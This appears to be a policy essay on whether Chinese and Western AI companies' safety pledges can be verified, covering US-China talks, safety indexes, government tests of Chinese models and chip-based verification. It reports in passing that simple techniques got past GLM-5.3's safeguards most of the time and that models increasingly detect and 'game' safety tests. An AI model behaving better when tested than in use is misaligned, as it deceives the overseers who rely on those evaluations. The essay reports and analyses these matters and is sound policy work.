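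In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to arrange meetings of experts on AI risk. The Washington Times (2023) reported warnings that China could not be trusted to keep a deal, but the Democrats it quoted wanted a law, which would be firmer than a deal. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu were promoting a bill, backed by four House Republicans, to keep a human in charge of any nuclear launch. Markey argued that nothing Xi told Biden would bind the next two presidents, "which is why you need laws". Chinese officials could raise the same doubt about American promises.

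The House China Committee (2025) wanted the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, to focus more on China. In May 2025, after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the commerce secretary. They suggested that the institute test the most advanced Chinese models, compare them with American ones, help companies prevent theft and prepare for developments in the competition with China. Under these proposals, the institute would study Chinese developers without asking them to take part. On the other side of the debate, Knight and Singer use jailbreak figures from later US government tests of DeepSeek's models to argue for talks.

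A year later, when the Trump administration was planning talks with China, Semafor reported the views of three senators, which did not divide neatly by party. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, favoured a dialogue that might produce "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was the most doubtful. He questioned whether China was a trustworthy partner and expected talks to involve theft of intellectual property. Three senators are too few to show where Congress stands, and all three were discussing talks between governments, not commitments by companies.

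### Allegations of foreign influence

In 2026 some politicians and advocacy groups shifted their attention from China's promises to its influence on the American AI debate. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) alleges that foreign state media, foreign billionaires, and nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai, have fuelled opposition to US data centres and export controls. The institute itself campaigns for American computing infrastructure.

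The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report also criticises two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan of CnAISDA, for speaking on a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol in April 2026. It describes both as government affiliates and points to their frequent appearances in Chinese state media. In Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash*, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, respected Sanders's concerns about AI but objected to discussing them with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party". This objection to including Chinese experts would apply equally to many Track 2 dialogues. The Bitcoin Policy Institute does not rule out official contact, and says the two governments may one day have to negotiate on AI safety.

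In July six House members cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute's May report when they asked the Justice Department to investigate possible violations of foreign-lobbying and disclosure laws. In their letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), they named Singham's network and the Party for Socialism and Liberation but did not accuse any organiser of the AI safety dialogues. When the institute's report came out, prosecutors had not charged any organisation in Singham's network under the foreign-agents law.

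### Talks between the two governments

The meetings that Biden and Xi promised in 2023 led to only one session on AI safety, in Geneva in May 2024, where American technical experts and Chinese diplomats talked past each other. President Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks in Beijing in May 2026, though AI was a minor subject there. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned technology issues. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that talks would look for ways to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

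Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of the new dialogue in New York in September. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump's public position was less cooperative. On the morning of his White House summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The next day, however, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which used Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

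Earlier hotlines give little reason for confidence. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect him. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS is more hopeful about the new channel because it only requires the two sides to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. Agreed contacts and definitions could help them establish the facts before either assumed an attack.

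Kimmel also asked thirteen experts to rate twelve possible topics for the dialogue. Seven of the experts were former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six worked on Track 2 dialogues or AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about almost everything. Kimmel found most of the participants through his own contacts, so the poll is only suggestive evidence that people with experience of official talks expect less from them.

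On 10 November, Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how far, because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" military operations.

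In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. McGuire recommended a similar combination of talks and tighter controls, although Washington still licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

None of these talks has brought a Chinese company into a safety pledge. Lim and Kok consider the private sector's absence a weakness of the September plan. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom they interviewed, expects companies in both countries to keep "pressing for an advantage" whatever the governments arrange.

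## What did the Chinese companies promise, and can anyone tell whether they kept it?

The Chinese AI Safety Commitments closely resemble the Seoul Commitments and match them word for word in places, so Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired them. Signatories of both promised to red-team their models, be open about what the models can do and where they fall short, and set up internal bodies responsible for safety. The two texts differ most on what a company must do when a test goes badly.

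| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Assess safety before release, then keep testing, with red-teaming and checks that the model behaves as intended |
| Bad results | Set thresholds of intolerable risk, and hold back any model that cannot be kept below them | Maintain a system for managing vulnerabilities and other risks, and fix them promptly |
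| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework | Be open about capabilities, limits and risks |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed security requirements |
| Open-source models | No equivalent line | A specific line on safety measures |

The Chinese companies can keep most of their promises in private. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can hack and whether they can copy themselves, but has not published the results. If so, DeepSeek has done some of what it promised in December 2024, but outsiders cannot confirm it. A safety framework, by contrast, is a public document, so anyone can check which Seoul signatories have published one.

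The July 2025 revision brought the Chinese text somewhat closer to the Seoul commitments. Signatories now promise to do more to assess how AI could be abused "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The clause sets no level of risk at which a company must stop.

### What does "safety" mean in China?

Singer saw the two pledges as a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries. In July 2025 Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, replied that the consensus was largely imagined. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Colville argued that the Chinese state uses it primarily to mean the security of the regime.

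His main evidence is a national standard for generative AI, published in spring 2025. It lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 pledge contributed to the standard.

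Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named none and praised the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also promoted official ones. He used the DeepSeek model through another company's service, so its answer probably came from its training rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

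Singer's comparison of the texts makes a good case that the Chinese drafters borrowed from Seoul, but it cannot show how the companies behave. Colville shows what companies must test for to get approval to launch a chatbot in China. His further claim, that the signatories understood their pledge in the same political sense, is less secure. A company that helped write a standard on one subject can still make a sincere promise about another, and a developer can ask its model 2,000 political questions and also check whether it would help someone make a pathogen. But the standard's 31 risks mostly concern content, discrimination, fair business, individual rights and reliability, so a company could meet the standard and call its model safe without testing for pathogens.

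Official guidance has since covered catastrophic risks more fully. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), drafted under the direction of the same internet regulator that enforces the political tests, makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles. It also calls AI innovation the first priority. Earlier editions were non-binding. Chinese officials therefore recognise the dangers that the Seoul signatories had in mind, but a company must satisfy the regulator about political content before launching a chatbot.

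### Who has kept the promise to publish?

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, as they had promised. The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had not, and neither had five of the other seventeen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, identifies those five as Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, IBM and Samsung. IBM and Samsung are borderline cases, because IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

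Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index scores nine companies from 0 to 4.3, including two Chinese companies that never signed at Seoul. METR's undated list still shows MiniMax and 01.AI without a framework too.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for risk assessment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
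| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D- | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. Hostility to China probably doesn't explain the Chinese companies' low grades. The panel included Zeng Yi of CnAISDA, Stuart Russell, who takes part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The institute also briefed the graders on Chinese regulation.

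The scores depend heavily on disclosure, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will score badly. The institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to take companies' statements as true. It also has its own views about AI, and one indicator rewards support for a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Zhipu's chief executive signed it, but no leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did.

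A company can also publish a framework without committing to much. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. Even a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score only a little over half marks.

There is less data on whether companies kept the Chinese pledge. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Concordia's 2026 figure is higher, at five of ten, but it covers a different group of companies.

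### Who tests Chinese models?

Chinese institutions do some of this work themselves. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with two kinds of limit. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may have to stay unreleased. The lines cover dangers including hacking, biological threats and loss of control. The two organisations also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step, because Chinese evaluators had previously done little testing for deception or for risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

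In November 2025 CAICT, the state think tank that announced the Chinese pledge, reported that two of the fifteen code-writing models it assessed from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series were high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes the Chinese AI industry, so it had little reason to exaggerate the danger. Shanghai AI Laboratory is also state-backed, and Concordia has an interest in showing that Chinese safety work is serious.

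The most detailed foreign tests come from governments. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model released in June 2026 by Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI found that it was as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and that its safeguards and security were mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that the model was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. UK AISI had estimated a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

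In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, but this result made a Chinese model look less dangerous than many Americans might have expected. The institutes publish their methods in some detail, and other laboratories can download the same models and repeat the work.

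Three things limit what outside tests can establish. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in use. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may also differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Foreign testers also depend on Chinese companies continuing to release their models' weights, or trained parameters. Popa (2026) reports in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that in July 2026 Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese open models.

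### Could an outsider catch a broken promise?

Seoul signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. To check this, an outsider needs to know what the thresholds are, what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and whether the company has held back models whose risks exceeded them.

Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 is a good test case, because Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and the model was good at hacking. The company presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports a planned delay of two weeks for safety tests and security improvements. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory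 publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons.

Zhipu released the weights on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the company acknowledged in the accompanying documentation that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. By Zhipu's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

A month later Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic sells a competing product and gains if customers think open Chinese models are dangerous. However, CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and anyone with enough computing power can check the bypass rates.

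Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Zhipu would have known when it released the weights that anyone who downloads them can run the model without the screening and monitoring, which leaves only the trained refusals.

Nobody outside Zhipu can tell whether the release broke its promise, because the company never published a threshold. The evidence supports critics who call the release careless, but to call it a breach they would need to know what level of hacking ability Zhipu considers intolerable and whether it thought its safeguards were good enough. Zhipu's failure to publish a framework is itself a breach, and it also makes the more important promise impossible to check.

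American companies have published thresholds, but outsiders know less about their models than about Chinese ones. Most American models are closed, so testers cannot inspect the weights and have to use the company's service or get special access. Much of the risk may come before release, when staff are using a model internally. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's outside testing was completed only after a period of broad internal use. At OpenAI, management can overrule the internal safety group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear who could stop a release if executives wanted it to go ahead. Outsiders in either country are unlikely to find out if a company quietly abandons a dangerous model or decides to keep it.

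The promise to stop has also become more conditional. Some American frameworks now let a company consider whether its competitors apply similar safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have supported the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify, so a Chinese signature alone would not satisfy them.

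### What would make the promises checkable?

The easiest improvement is for Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI to publish the frameworks they already promised, with measurable thresholds. Testers could then check a released model against the company's own limits. Western companies would have to improve too, since few of their thresholds are numerical.

Companies can also let outsiders test a model before release or review whether the company followed its own procedures. Both practices exist in the United States, though some developers pay their testers and few reviews are fully independent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR examined the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but no Chinese company did. Whistleblowers are another possible source of information, but of the nine companies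 in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy.

All these methods depend on the company's consent or an employee's courage. Governments that distrust each other would want something stronger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose verification through chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. It would work in three steps:

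1. Governments locate existing AI chips, using purchase records, power consumption, intelligence and inspections, and track new ones from the factory.
2. They move any large group of chips into monitored facilities. The limit would be the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Inspectors check whether the chips are training new models or only running existing ones.

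Governments could begin the first step with existing methods. The third step would at first require inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips, because tamper-resistant devices that could automate the job still need development. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, so their scheme is far more intrusive than a check on company pledges would need to be. They acknowledge that there is no political will for it.

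Counting chips can reveal that a company is training something large, but not whether the result could help build a weapon. GLM-5.3 used the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes all the improvement to further training. An inspector watching only for a new base model would have missed the jump in hacking ability. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research and interview researchers, because better methods can make models more capable without larger training runs.

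McGuire is therefore about right that nobody could verify a Chinese promise about secret models or decisions to halt. That view is too pessimistic about open-weight models, which can be checked after release, although by then it is too late to recall them.

### How the Entity List gets in the way

The more useful checks require the company's cooperation, and US export law makes that harder. The US added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later. American testers can still download Zhipu's published models, and CAISI has done so repeatedly. But testing an unreleased model would require private technical exchanges with a listed company. If testers found a way around the model's safeguards, explaining in detail how to fix the problem might count as transferring technology. That uncertainty would discourage a cautious university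 or company from trying.

The hawks have a reason for the restriction, since the US government usually lists organisations for links to foreign military activity. The House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, though Zhipu denies military ties. An exception for safety testing would therefore be hard to get approved in Washington, even though Zhipu is the Chinese company whose unreleased models American testers have most reason to see.
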